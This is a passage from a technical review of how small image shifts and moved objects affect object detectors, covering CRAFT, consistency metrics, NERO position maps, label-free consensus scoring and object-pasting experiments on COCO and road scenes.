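Sign readers and translation apps must first find the words in a picture. *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* (Glitzner, Neudeck and Härtinger, 2022) applies the idea behind ΔAP to CRAFT, a network that finds characters and joins them into words. Shifting a photograph by one pixel sometimes made CRAFT report text where there was none or split a word into two boxes.

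They first tried an artificial case, training the network to mark a white × on a black background. During training the × appeared only at every fourth pixel, and they then moved it across the picture one pixel at a time. The peak response should have been 1.0 everywhere, but it swung between 0.4 and 1.0 with a period of four pixels. The network had learned the training positions but did not generalize to the three positions between them. The period matches the spacing of the training positions, not the network's stride of 32, so one cannot always tell from the period of an error which layer caused it.

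For real photographs, Glitzner and colleagues used the test sets of the ICDAR 2013 and ICDAR 2015 competitions. They cut 33 windows from each picture, shifted from 16 pixels left to 16 pixels right, to cover a full stride of 32 pixels. They left out every picture in which a window would have cut off text, which left 157 of 233 pictures from 2013 and 269 of 500 from 2015. Their score was the harmonic mean of precision and recall at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Unlike AP, it describes a single operating point, so it does not depend on how the detector ranks its boxes.

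The gap between the best and worst scores was 12.91 points on the 2013 pictures and 21.69 points on the 2015 pictures, which contain more text and smaller text. The same network scored 81.88% and 72.24% on the ordinary test sets. Smoothing layers inside the network narrowed both gaps.

How alarming these gaps are depends on whether the paper chose one shift for all pictures or a separate shift for each, which it leaves unclear. Its formula takes the best and worst scores over all shifts in the range, which suggests a common shift. But the paper also states that it follows Manfredi and Wang, who chose a position for each picture. The size of the gaps suggests that it chose the shifts separately. Words in different photographs align with the network's grid in unrelated ways, so a common shift should help about as many words as it harms, which would make a swing of 21.69 points across 269 pictures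 hard to explain.

The test covers only horizontal shifts by whole pixels. It also leaves out pictures with text near the edge, where padding does the most harm. Glitzner and colleagues propose a dedicated dataset that also includes shifts by fractions of a pixel.

### Counting detections that survive a shift

Measuring how often a shift changes the output doesn't require a search. For classifiers, *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* measures how often the network gives the same label to two randomly shifted copies of an image. This measure, called consistency, needs no correct labels because it only compares the network's outputs with each other.

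A detector returns a list of objects, so its consistency has to be defined object by object. Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, did this for neighbouring frames of a video. They take the labelled objects that are visible in both frames and count those that the detector finds in one frame and misses in the other:

consistency = (shared objects − found only in the first − found only in the second) / shared objects.

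If two people are visible in both frames, and the detector finds one in both frames and the other only in the first, consistency is (2 − 1 − 0) / 2 = 0.5. The score is 1 if the detector finds the same objects both times. If recall is 0.84 in both runs, up to 32 of every 100 outcomes can differ, as calculated earlier, so consistency can be anywhere from 0.68 to 1.

Tung and colleagues needed videos in which each person has an identity number, because otherwise they could not tell whether two boxes in different frames belonged to the same person. Matching boxes is easy with shifted images because the tester knows how far the image moved. Each labelled box therefore has an exact counterpart, and the formula applies unchanged.

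Across videos from a tracking competition, the consistency of four detectors ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN were more consistent and more accurate than the one-stage detectors RetinaNet and SSD. In two frames taken 0.03 seconds apart, Mask R-CNN found a man but missed a woman in the first, and found the woman but missed the man in the second. It found three of the four people in both frames, so its accuracy did not change. These figures do not measure sensitivity to shifts alone, because people move and the light and sensor noise change between frames.

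A detector that never finds anything has a consistency of 1, as Tung and colleagues point out, so consistency is meaningful only alongside recall. The share of detections that survive the shift avoids this problem because it leaves out objects that the detector missed in both versions. Neither measure counts new false alarms that appear after the shift. A tester can count those by matching boxes in the shifted image back to boxes in the original.

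Both numbers also depend on a confidence threshold, which Tung and colleagues set at 0.7. A fall from 0.71 to 0.69 therefore counts as a lost object, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.71 isn't counted. Azulay and Weiss faced the same problem with classifiers and reported both the probability that a one-pixel shift changes the top label and the average change in that label's probability. The second measure shows whether the label changes only because two classes were nearly tied. For detectors, the equivalent is the average change in confidence per matched object.

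The same network design can be more than twice as sensitive to shifts depending on who trained and packaged it. In Azulay and Weiss's tests, a one-pixel shift changed the label of 6.1% of cropped pictures for the PyTorch version of ResNet-50 and 14% for the Keras version. A result for "Faster R-CNN" therefore applies only to the trained weights that were tested, not to the design in general.

### Average case and worst case

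Consistency is an average over random shifts, while ΔAP is a worst case, and the two can differ widely. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) measured both an average and a worst case on the same classifiers. They cropped 224 × 224 pixel windows from 256 × 256 images and compared the label before and after moving the window, which imitates a small turn of the camera. Consistency is the percentage of images that keep their label after a random shift, and adversarial robustness is the percentage that keep it under the most harmful shift allowed.

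| Classifier | Random shift, 1 pixel | Worst shift, 1 pixel | Random shift, 9 pixels | Worst shift, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 96.1 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 95.9 | 84.2 |
| Alias-free network | 99.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 87.7 |

ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, and DINOv2 is a large transformer trained on unlabelled images. Michaeli and colleagues designed the alias-free network to resist circular shifts. As the shift grows from 1 to 9 pixels, ConvNeXt-T's consistency falls by 3.3 points and its worst case by 14.6. So most of the extra harm from longer shifts occurs at rare bad positions, as in the model above.

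A shift can change a network's internal representation of an image without changing the label. Shifman and Weiss also used each network's representation of an image to find the most similar of 1,300 other images of the same class. For DINOv2, the worst one-pixel shift changed the search result for about 38% of images but the label for only 6.5%. The label changes only when the representation crosses a boundary between classes. Similarly, a detector applies several thresholds to produce its final list of boxes, so a test that only counts lost boxes will miss changes that don't cross a threshold.

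Michaeli and Soudry report worst-case accuracy, which is closer to the lower end of ΔAP. XCiT-Nano, a small transformer, classified 70.4% of pictures correctly and kept the same label for 83.7% of pictures after a random circular shift. Its accuracy under the worst whole-pixel shift for each picture was 50.9%. The accuracy of the larger XCiT-Small fell from 82.0% to 70.9%. These networks are classifiers, so their figures don't measure the size of the effect in detectors, but the average and worst case for the same network can be nearly 20 points apart.

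For a detector, the worst case can be computed for each object instead of each picture. The tester runs the detector at a fixed list of offsets and records the lowest confidence that each labelled object's matching box receives at any offset, counting a miss as zero. This needs no search, because each object has its own worst offset and detections are not ranked together. Unlike ΔAP, the result shows which people the detector misses and how small they are. The measure ignores false alarms. It also becomes stricter as offsets are added, so results are comparable only if they use the same list.

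The opposite choice is to shift all images by the same offset, compute AP, and repeat for each offset. In the model above, the spread in AP across offsets was only about one point because gains and losses cancelled out. This test is still good for finding a fault tied to a particular offset or direction. Zhao and colleagues build on it by plotting a score for every offset.

### Using the detector's own boxes as labels

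Testers without labels can move the detector's boxes for the unshifted image by the offset, then score its output for the shifted image against them. *Demonstrating Affine Transformations*, a tutorial for NRTK, a toolkit for testing the robustness of image models, does this. With no shift, the AP50 is 1.0 by definition. Any lower value means the output changed, whether or not the original detections were right.

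The tutorial randomly shifts a single drone photograph, 960 pixels wide, by up to 100 pixels and fills the empty area with black. The small detector YOLO11n had found 23 objects in the unshifted photograph. AP50 falls steeply as soon as the photograph is shifted and reaches 0 once the maximum shift passes about 20 pixels. The tutorial suggests that the black area may be the cause.

A strip 20 pixels wide is unlikely to make a detector lose every car in a picture of that size. However, AP50 would be 0 if the reference boxes had stayed in place while the picture moved, because, as calculated earlier, a box 40 pixels wide that stays behind fails after about 13 pixels. Small objects would then fail before medium-sized ones, as the tutorial reports. Before blaming the detector, a tester can check for this error by moving the original boxes by the offset and scoring them against the reference,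 which must give an AP of 1.0 at every offset.

### Current detectors

Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, RetinaNet from 2017 and CenterNet from 2019. There appears to be no published study of how one-pixel shifts affect the AP of DETR-type detectors or current YOLO models. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested recent models of both kinds but did not shift whole images.

The closest thing to a one-pixel test is an undated post on the user forum of Ultralytics, the company that distributes the YOLO models. *Periodic confidence oscillations under 1px circular vertical shifts in YOLOv8 and RT-DETR* describes a test on images that each contain one defect covering 1–4% of the area. The user shifted the images vertically one pixel at a time, moving the rows that left the bottom back to the top. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a DETR-type detector built for speed, both found the defect at nearly every offset, but their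 confidence rose and fell with a period of about 32 pixels.

The user also tested YOLO26, which has no non-maximum suppression, and found the same period, so duplicate removal cannot be responsible. Removing only the outputs that YOLOv8 predicts from its coarsest feature map left the period at 32 pixels, but removing the feature map itself, so that the largest stride was 16, reduced the period to 16 pixels. This is direct evidence that skipped grid positions cause the periodicity, in detectors several years newer than those of Manfredi and Wang. RT-DETR probably behaves the same way because its transformer works on feature maps from a convolutional network with the same strides.

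The post also shows that "one pixel" is ambiguous, because both detectors first shrink their input to 640 pixels. For 1700 × 1200 pictures, the period was 85 pixels for YOLOv8 and 60 for RT-DETR, because YOLOv8's software keeps the picture's proportions and RT-DETR's stretches it to a square. Shifting the original picture by one pixel thus moves the content that the network receives by 0.38 pixels for YOLOv8 and 0.53 for RT-DETR. A tester who compares two detectors has to state whether the shift happens before or after the resizing.

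Because the period is 32 pixels, an object can align with the coarsest grid in 1,024 ways, and a one-pixel test (M = 1) covers only 4 of them for each picture. Manfredi and Wang's 15-pixel test covers 256, or a quarter. Covering all of them requires M = 31 and, for COCO, just over five million runs of the detector. At 100 pictures per second, that takes about 14 hours on one machine, which is practical for a developer testing one model before release.

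The forum results don't establish how much the oscillation matters. The user rescaled each stretch of the confidence curve to the same spread before looking for a period, so a swing from 0.90 to 0.91 would produce as clear a pattern as a swing from 0.40 to 0.90. The post gives no AP or ΔAP, and the pictures show single defects, not street scenes. Recall stayed close to 1, so the detectors still found nearly all the objects, at least when they were fairly large. A swing of the same size would cause missed detections among small and distant objects, whose confidence starts closer to the threshold.

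## Mapping detection quality over every position

ΔAP shows how sensitive a detector is to shifts, but not where in the frame it fails. Zhao and colleagues' NERO (Non-Equivariance Revealed on Orbits) replaces the single score with a position map. The map plots the detector's score at every offset in an image's orbit, so weak regions appear as dark patches.

### The map of one image

To fill in one cell of the map, the tester shifts the image by that cell's offset, runs the detector, and scores its output against the labelled box after shifting the box by the same amount. The column gives the horizontal offset and the row gives the vertical offset, with the unshifted image in the middle. Any score can be used, and for object detection Zhao and colleagues used the IoU between the label and the detector's most confident box.

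A perfectly equivariant detector gives a flat map, because its box moves with the label and their overlap never changes. But a flat map does not prove equivariance. Suppose a detector's box for a person 40 pixels wide is 5 pixels too far left at half of the offsets and 5 pixels too far right at the others. The IoU is always 35/45 = 0.78, so the map is flat, although the box jumps by 10 pixels relative to the person.

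A map can also look flat because of its colour scale. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* shows its maps of digit classifiers on two scales. The modified network's map looks nearly uniform on a scale shared with the unmodified VGG-16, and its vertical bands are visible only when it has its own scale. Readers therefore need to know the range of the scale to interpret the colours.

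### From one image to a dataset

For a whole dataset, NERO averages the scores of all images at each offset. This works best if every object starts in the same place, such as the centre, because each offset then corresponds to one place in the frame. A blind spot like the traffic-light detector's then darkens the same cells for every image. If the objects start in different places, the same offset can move one object into the blind spot and another out of it, so averaging blurs the spot.

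The averaged map can also hide how a detector fails. Suppose there are 100 images with one object each. One detector misses each object at a tenth of the offsets, but at different offsets in each image. Another misses 10 of the objects at every offset and finds the other 90 everywhere. Both averaged maps are flat at about 0.90, even though the first detector loses every object at some offset and shifts never change which objects the second one finds.

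NERO's third plot, a scatterplot with one dot per image, can separate these cases. The program treats each image's map as a list of numbers and uses a technique such as principal component analysis to place similar maps close together. Each dot's colour shows either the mean or the variance of its image's map. If colour shows variance, the steady detector's dots would all have the colour for zero. Clicking a dot opens that image's map, and clicking a cell of the map shows the shifted image with the detector's boxes.

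The scatterplot groups maps by where the failures lie rather than by their shape. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they rotated handwritten digits instead of shifting them. Maps of similar shape lay far apart if they pointed in different directions. With shifts, two maps might be perfect except for a dark patch of 100 cells, on the left in one and on the right in the other. They differ from each other in 200 cells, but each differs from a perfect map in only 100. The plot may therefore place both closer to a perfect map than to each other, although a tester would probably want them grouped as the same kind of fault.

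### An experiment with Faster R-CNN

Zhao and colleagues tested the maps on versions of Faster R-CNN that they had trained to differ in a known way. They cut a 128 × 128 pixel window around an object from one of five COCO classes (car, bottle, cup, chair and book). They then moved the window up to 64 pixels in each direction, which shifted the object within the frame without adding a black border. A map with one cell for every whole-pixel offset has 129 × 129 = 16,641 cells.

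One version was trained only on centred objects, another on objects at random offsets across the whole range, and others on objects with intermediate ranges of random offsets. The version trained on centred objects produced a small bright spot in the middle of the averaged map and did poorly elsewhere. The bright area widened as the training offsets grew, and with the full range it became broad and even.

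Zhao and colleagues had predicted this result. They trained the detectors differently to create known differences between them, not to show that random offsets help. The experiment therefore shows that the maps can reveal a large difference in equivariance, but not how a detector trained in the usual way on whole photographs would perform.

The maps are also harder to interpret near their edges, where the window cuts off part of the object. At an offset of 64 pixels, the object's centre lies on the edge of the window and half of the object is out of view. A box that fits the visible half exactly has an IoU of 0.5 with the full label, but 1.0 with a label cut off at the window's edge. A map can therefore turn dark near its edges because of how the tester treats the labels. The labelled boxes covered between 1% and 50% of the window, so this effect begins at different offsets for different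 objects. A square object of the largest size is about 90 pixels wide and reaches the edge after a shift of about 19 pixels, while one of the smallest size is about 13 pixels wide and reaches it after about 58.

Moving the window also changes the surroundings, so a drop in the score may come from a confusing neighbouring object that has just come into view. The test also excludes objects near the border, which detectors find hardest, because the window had to stay inside the photograph at every offset. The object's centre therefore had to be at least 128 pixels from each edge, which leaves only 28% of the area of a 640 × 480 pixel photograph.

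### What a dark patch can mean

Even the version trained on random offsets had dark patches at the left edge of its map for one image. Zhao and colleagues compared a dark position with a nearby bright one. At both, the detector predicted three boxes, one of which had an IoU of about 0.7 with the label. This box had the highest confidence at the bright position but not at the dark one. The map scored only the most confident box, so the dark position looked like a missed object even though the detector had predicted a good box there.

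Whether this matters depends on how the boxes are used. If the image were the whole test set, AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 would fall from 1.0 to 0.5 when the good box dropped to second place. But a braking system that reacts to every box above a fixed confidence might be unaffected, as long as the good box stayed above that confidence.

Scoring only the top box can also penalise a correct detector. Zhao and colleagues did not require each window to contain only one object. If a window shows several books on a shelf, the detector may box all of them correctly but be most confident about a neighbour of the labelled book. The window's cell in the map is then dark.

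Two more maps would help distinguish these cases. One would show the best IoU among all boxes above the confidence threshold, and the other would show the confidence of the box that achieved it. If a patch is dark only in the original map, the problem is how the detector ranks its boxes. If the best IoU is also low there, the detector has lost the object or misplaced its box.

There is little evidence that the maps help people. One researcher tried the object detection program for about ten minutes after some guided examples and found the averaged maps quick to compare. That supports their readability, but nobody measured whether people choose better detectors with them. Zhao's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Enhanced Data Utilization for Efficient and Trustworthy Deep Learning*, describes the same detection experiment, but the expert's background and the wording of the comments differ, so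 it may report a second interview.

The dissertation also argues that NERO makes thorough testing possible without a large dataset. One image yields thousands of scores, but they all concern the same object, so testing a detector on other objects still takes many images. Zhao and colleagues presented NERO at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. There appears to be no published NERO map of a detector newer than Faster R-CNN.

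### Maps without labels

Zhao and colleagues also propose a substitute for labels, which they call consensus. The tester runs the detector on every shifted version of an image, moves each predicted box back by its offset, and averages the results:

consensus(x) = average over all offsets t of T_−t f(T_t x).

For boxes, this means averaging the positions of the corners. The consensus box then takes the place of the label.

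Suppose a detector's boxes for a person are always 40 pixels wide and have the correct top and bottom edges, so only the left and right edges matter. The tester shifts the image to the right by 0, 5, 10 and 15 pixels:

| Offset | Predicted edges | Edges after moving back | IoU with consensus | IoU with label at 100–140 | IoU with label at 120–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 140 | 100, 140 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
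| 5 | 107, 147 | 102, 142 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 110, 150 | 100, 140 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 109, 149 | 94, 134 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

The four left edges average 99 and the right edges average 139, so the consensus box spans 99–139. If the person really stands at 100–140 in the unshifted image, scoring against the consensus gives nearly the same result as scoring against the label, with the worst box at an offset of 15 and the second worst at 5. The bad box at 15 pulls the average one pixel to the left, so the two exact boxes score only 0.95. Using the median of the edges would avoid this.

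If the person stands at 120–160, the detector has boxed something beside them, perhaps a signpost. Every box then fails the usual IoU threshold of 0.5 with the person's true box, but the scores against the consensus do not change, so they cannot be used to detect consistent errors.

This is not a defect when testing equivariance alone, because the equation f(T_t x) = T_t f(x) does not involve the label either. Consensus even has an advantage here, because an equivariant detector scores exactly 1.00 against its consensus at every offset. The box that jumped between 5 pixels left and 5 pixels right scores 0.78 everywhere, so the detector is not equivariant even though the map is flat.

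Averaging corners fails when the most confident box switches between objects. Suppose two people, each 40 pixels wide, stand with their centres 60 pixels apart, and the detector's top box is on one person at half of the offsets and on the other at the rest. The average box is centred midway between them and has an IoU of 10/70 = 0.14 with every prediction. The whole map is dark, even if the detector boxed both people perfectly each time. To avoid this, the tester has to group the boxes by object before averaging.

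The tester also needs a rule for missing boxes. If they are left out, a person found at only two of a thousand offsets may have a nearly perfect consensus. Counting each missing box as an IoU of 0 solves this, except for objects that the detector never finds, because they produce no boxes at any offset.

Zhao and colleagues compared maps made with labels to maps made with consensus, for one image and two versions of the detector, and found them very similar. They say they did not measure how reliable consensus is, or how much it depends on the detector already working reasonably well.

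Research on other label-free scores suggests that agreement between a detector's predictions reflects its quality only if the detector is already fairly good. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) changes the appearance of an image, for example by simulating different weather, and measures how well the detector's boxes overlap between the versions. In the paper's simplified model, a detector finds a single object with probability p in each version, and any two versions agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.905 for both an excellent detector with p = 0.95 and a useless one with p = 0.05, and more agreement means a better detector only if p is above 0.5. The actual score avoids part of the problem by giving 0 to two versions that both lack boxes, but a detector that boxes the same wrong thing every time would still score well.

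They also compared two detectors on KITTI, a dataset of road scenes, and checked whether their score and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rated the same one higher. The two measures agreed on 95% of the images that remained after the researchers excluded those on which either measure showed no clear difference. This rule kept only 36% of the images on which F1 clearly favoured one detector. A looser rule kept 67% of them, but agreement fell to 75%. A label-free score can therefore identify some clear differences, but it often can't show which detector is better on a particular image.

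Agreement can also be a sign of poor detection. In *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) estimate mAP without labels by comparing each final box with the overlapping candidates that non-maximum suppression removed. Among low-confidence boxes, closer agreement went with lower mAP, which they attribute to detectors repeatedly boxing places that contain no object. Confident boxes surrounded by other confident candidates went with higher mAP. A tester who uses consensus should therefore also check the boxes' confidence and label at least a sample of the images.

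### Numbers that keep the message of a map

Developers who compare dozens of detectors cannot study thousands of maps, so they need to summarise them. The mean is a poor choice. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications* contains a real example from image classification. It shifted photographs by up to 50 pixels in each direction and compared the classifier VGG-16 with a modified version that averages features over all positions at several depths:

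| | Mean accuracy over all offsets | Standard deviation | Mean loss compared with the centred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Modified network | 0.636 | 0.015 | 0.05 |

The two networks' mean accuracies over all offsets are practically equal. Adding the mean loss to the mean accuracy gives an accuracy on centred images of about 0.73 for the unmodified network and 0.69 for the modified one, so a test on centred images would favour the unmodified network by four points. Only the standard deviation shows that the modified network's accuracy varies less than half as much across offsets.

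The standard deviation still ignores where the weak cells lie. Consider maps of recall with 10 × 10 cells. The even map has a recall of 0.90 in every cell. The other two have a recall of 1.00 in 90 cells and 0 in the remaining 10. In the scattered map, no two of the failing cells touch, while in the patchy map they form a block two cells high and five wide:

| | Even map | Scattered map | Patchy map |
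|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 5th percentile | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Area below 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Largest connected failing region | none | 1 cell | 10 cells |

The scattered and patchy maps differ only in the last row, but the difference could matter on a road. If a pedestrian moves sideways by one cell per video frame, the detector with the patchy map can miss them in five consecutive frames, while the one with the scattered map never misses them twice in a row.

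The minimum is the strictest of these numbers, but also the one that chance affects most. Suppose a detector finds each of 100 objects at a random 90% of offsets, so that no region is weaker than any other. The lowest of the 16,641 cells in the averaged map would still almost certainly be below 0.80. The minimum is also misleading if the map includes offsets at which the frame cuts off the object, because it will then usually lie in a corner, where only a quarter of the object may be visible. Testers should exclude such offsets or report them separately.

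A low percentile is less sensitive to chance, but it can hide small blind spots. A spot of 10 × 10 pixels covers 0.6% of the 16,641 cells, so it has little effect on the 5th percentile even if the detector finds nothing there. The area below a threshold includes the spot, and the largest connected region shows that its cells are adjacent. Both measures depend on the threshold, which testers should choose before they see the maps, for example from the confidence that a braking system requires. They should also report the region's size in pixels, so that maps with different offset spacing are comparable.

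*CIVET* (2025) shows how easily a mean can hide errors at a single position. It tests vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, by placing one object in each cell of a 9 × 9 grid in turn. One model, Molmo, recognised shapes with a mean accuracy of 100%, yet made errors when the object was in the top right corner. Each cell makes up only 1.2% of the grid, so if accuracy fell to 60% in one cell and stayed perfect elsewhere, the mean would be 99.5%, which rounds to 100%.

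These numbers also depend on whether testers calculate them from the averaged map or from each image's own map. In the earlier example, the erratic and steady detectors have the same averaged map, so they get the same numbers from it. In the per-image maps, the erratic detector falls below the threshold at 10% of positions in all 100 images, while the steady detector falls below it at every position in ten images and at none in the other 90.

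Maps of street scenes suggest that the failures of current detectors differ from image to image. Mütze and colleagues also placed generated objects at random positions on the road, using 2,000 copies of each selected scene. For each pixel, they plotted the share of the objects covering it that the detector found. Grounding DINO's misses clustered in different parts of the road in different scenes, and the clusters moved when the prompt or the model changed. Averaging the maps over many scenes would have blurred or removed these clusters.

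The generated objects covered some pixels much less often than others because their positions were random. Mütze and colleagues warn that this makes recall values of exactly 0 or 1 more common at the outer border of the mapped area. A pixel covered by just two objects can only have a recall of 0, 0.5 or 1. Testers who report the minimum or the largest failing region of such a map should first remove the cells with too few objects, or the weakest region may just be the one with the least data.

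## Moving one object through a fixed scene

Shifting a whole image moves a person and the road together, so to test whether a detector would find the same person elsewhere on that road, a tester has to move the person alone. The usual way is to cut an object out of a photograph along its outline, paste it at many points in a scene and run the detector on each composite. If the object comes from the same scene, the tester also has to fill the hole it leaves. This test keeps a real scene around the object, unlike the *Zone Evaluation* experiment, which placed cropped objects in a 3 × 3 grid on black images.

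### An elephant in a living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room at one position after another. They used a version of Faster R-CNN, the strongest of the five detectors they tried. At many positions it missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. Its output also changed for objects that the elephant did not touch. At some positions it no longer detected a cup and a book, and at another it changed a chair's label to couch.

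To measure the effect on the other objects, they moved pasted objects through 29 images in steps of five pixels. At each position they paired the detector's boxes with its boxes for the unedited image, added up the IoUs of the pairs, and divided by the number of boxes. A score of 1 means that every original box survived unchanged. The table gives the percentage of positions at which the score fell below a threshold:

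| Positions included | Score below 0.5 | Below 0.7 | Below 0.95 | Below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other object | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| Pasted object covers no other object | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9.0 | 22.4 |

Most of the damage comes from the pasted object hiding others, but some occurs even when it hides nothing. The lower thresholds also don't count some lost detections as changes. If the detector loses one of four objects in a scene, the score is 3/4 = 0.75, which does not count as a change at 0.5 or 0.7.

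The table leaves out the pasted object, so it doesn't show how often an elephant goes undetected. The evidence that this happens is a set of examples, some of which the researchers picked by ranking images by how many new classes appeared.

"The Elephant in the Room" suggests that detections change after an object is pasted into a scene mainly because the features of neighbouring objects interfere. In one example, the detector YOLOv3 labelled a half-hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the cat's box made no difference, but blanking out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat restored the label "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog". Non-maximum suppression may spread such effects further. For example, suppression may delete a box on object B because it overlaps the box on object A. If the pasted object then hides A, the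 box on B can reappear.

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2019) automates the check on neighbouring objects with a program called MetaOD, which inserts an object where it overlaps nothing and tests whether the detector still returns the same other objects. MetaOD found errors in 38,345 of 292,206 images (13%) across four commercial services and four public models. It searches for positions that are likely to cause errors, so this rate does not apply to random positions. It ignores the detection of the inserted object because an unnatural edge around that object can itself change the prediction.

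### Moving COCO objects within their own pictures

Zlotnikov and colleagues did score the moved object. Besides the background swaps described earlier, they moved one object per COCO picture up, down, left or right by 5, 10, 20 or 40% of the picture's size. They filled the hole with LaMa, a network trained to replace removed objects with matching background. They used only pictures whose object could move the full 40% in some direction without overlapping another labelled object. This left 1,355 of 4,952 pictures, so the test largely excludes crowded scenes.

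The five detectors were Faster R-CNN, the one-stage YOLO26M, and three of the DETR type: Deformable DETR and the more recent RF-DETR and D-FINE. Relative AP is the average AP50 over the four distances divided by the AP50 on the unedited pictures, so 1 means no loss. The other columns give changes for the moved objects at a confidence threshold of 0.25:

| Detector | Relative AP | Missed objects | False positives | Boxes returned |
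|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.89 | +40.7% | −28.9% | −17.7% |
| Deformable DETR | 0.93 | +8.9% | −2.5% | −5.8% |
| RF-DETR | 0.93 | +12.0% | −21.7% | −7.0% |
| D-FINE | 0.95 | +20.7% | −19.8% | −10.5% |
| YOLO26M | 1.02 | −0.2% | −25.9% | −5.7% |

Translation gave a mean relative AP of 0.94, making it the mildest of the harmful changes tested. Shrinking the object gave 0.81 and rotating it gave 0.57, while enlarging it helped slightly (1.05). Translation increased misses by 16.4% on average. The paper's summary table lists this figure as −16.4%, but that lies outside the range given beside it, so the minus sign must be a mistake.

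As with the background swaps, AP hides much of the lost recall. D-FINE kept more of its AP than Deformable DETR, yet its misses rose more than twice as much, probably in part because it also returned fewer false positives, which helps keep AP high. The same mismatch between AP and misses appeared on a larger scale with COCO-O, a test set that includes paintings, cartoons and sketches. All five detectors lost about half their mAP on it (between 49.6% and 50.8%), but when Zlotnikov and colleagues swapped the backgrounds of ordinary pictures, the rise in misses ranged from 23.5% to 71.8%.

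Scoring every labelled object in the picture, not just the moved one, reduces Faster R-CNN's increase in misses from 40.7% to 8.2%, because most of the objects stayed where they were. For YOLO26M, it raises the change in misses from −0.2% to +2.5%. YOLO26M missed no more of the moved objects than before, so its extra misses must be among objects that never moved. Some of these misses may be beside the filled hole, and others may be remote effects like those Rosenfeld and colleagues saw.

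### Training on moved objects

Zlotnikov and colleagues also retrained YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training pictures plus about 11,000 edited ones. When the extra pictures contained moved objects, AP50 on 990 unedited test pictures rose from 0.877 to 0.900 and misses fell by 18.7%. Other edits worked about as well. Replacing backgrounds with noise gave an AP50 of 0.904 and 22.0% fewer misses, so the gain does not seem to come specifically from seeing objects in new places.

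The reported AP50 may also ignore false alarms. For every version of the detector, AP50 and the number of misses per picture add up to exactly 1.000, which would happen if the score were simply the recall for one object per picture. The retrained versions returned 22 to 36% more boxes than the baseline, and the published comparison does not show how many of those were wrong.

In an older experiment with a different result, *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding*, Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018) pasted objects at random places in PASCAL VOC's training pictures. This did not improve the detector, no matter how they blended the edges. Pasting helped only when a second network chose places whose surroundings suited the object. The researchers suggest that random placement forces a detector to ignore context and rely on the object's appearance. That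 may lower AP on ordinary photographs, but a developer who wants to detect pedestrians in unusual places might accept the loss.

### Generated objects on real roads

Mütze and colleagues made 2,000 copies of each selected street scene, each with a generated object instead of a pasted one. The object was centred on the road in 1,600 copies and along the road's edge in the other 400. Its box was always 100 × 130 pixels. They left out points near the border of the picture because the generator needed a full 512 × 512 pixel window around each object, so the test cannot reveal failures caused by padding at the picture's edge.

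In one scene, Grounding DINO usually found objects generated where the real object had stood. When the objects were spread over the road, it missed most in the lower right corner and many in the upper left. In scenes where it usually missed objects at the original spot, it did well in other parts of the road. Mütze and colleagues infer that difficulty depends more on the location within a scene than on the scene itself. The misses also clustered when every object was a "robot", so the clusters did not come from mixing easy and hard kinds of object.

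YOLO-World, tested on the same scene with the same prompt, missed objects in most parts of the road, while Grounding DINO had distinct blind spots and was more reliable elsewhere. There are no overall figures for the random positions, but there are for 3,539 generated objects at the original spots, scored at a confidence threshold of 0.1:

| Detector | Missed, prompt "object" | Missed, prompt "object on the street" | Unmatched boxes per picture, second prompt |
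|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 16% | 26% | 9.5 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 25% | 26% | 2.2 |
| MDETR | 38% | 31% | 4.4 |
| YOLO-World | 89% | 49% | 1.1 |

Three extra words in the prompt changed YOLO-World's miss rate by 40 percentage points, more than the gap between most of the detectors. Faster R-CNN, which takes no prompt, had a miss rate of 38% and returned 11.4 unmatched boxes per picture. Many unmatched boxes may be correct detections of objects that nobody labelled. Still, returning more boxes gives a detector more chances to hit the object.

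Misses on generated objects only moderately predict misses on real ones. In the fixed-spot test, the number of misses per scene correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 between the four generator settings, but only at 0.44 to 0.61 with misses on the real objects. Part of this gap is unavoidable because each scene has just one real object, which is either found or missed.

### What CLIP's centre bias does not prove

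A detector may have weak regions because the network that supplies its image features is biased. Some open-vocabulary detectors build on CLIP's image encoder, and *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* tested 17 models of the CLIP family and found a centre bias in all of them. Each model saw photographs of a small object on, under or beside a table or chair and had to choose the caption that named both things. OpenCLIP's larger model was right for 87.6% of the photographs with the small object near the centre and 46.0% of the others. Across the 17 models, the gap ranged from 17.5 to 56 percentage points.

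Most of that gap may not be due to position. When the researchers fixed the object's size and placed it in a 7 × 7 grid, four models averaged 25.5% in the central cell and 22.1% in the outer ring. That is a difference of only about 3 points, although such low accuracy leaves less room for a gap.

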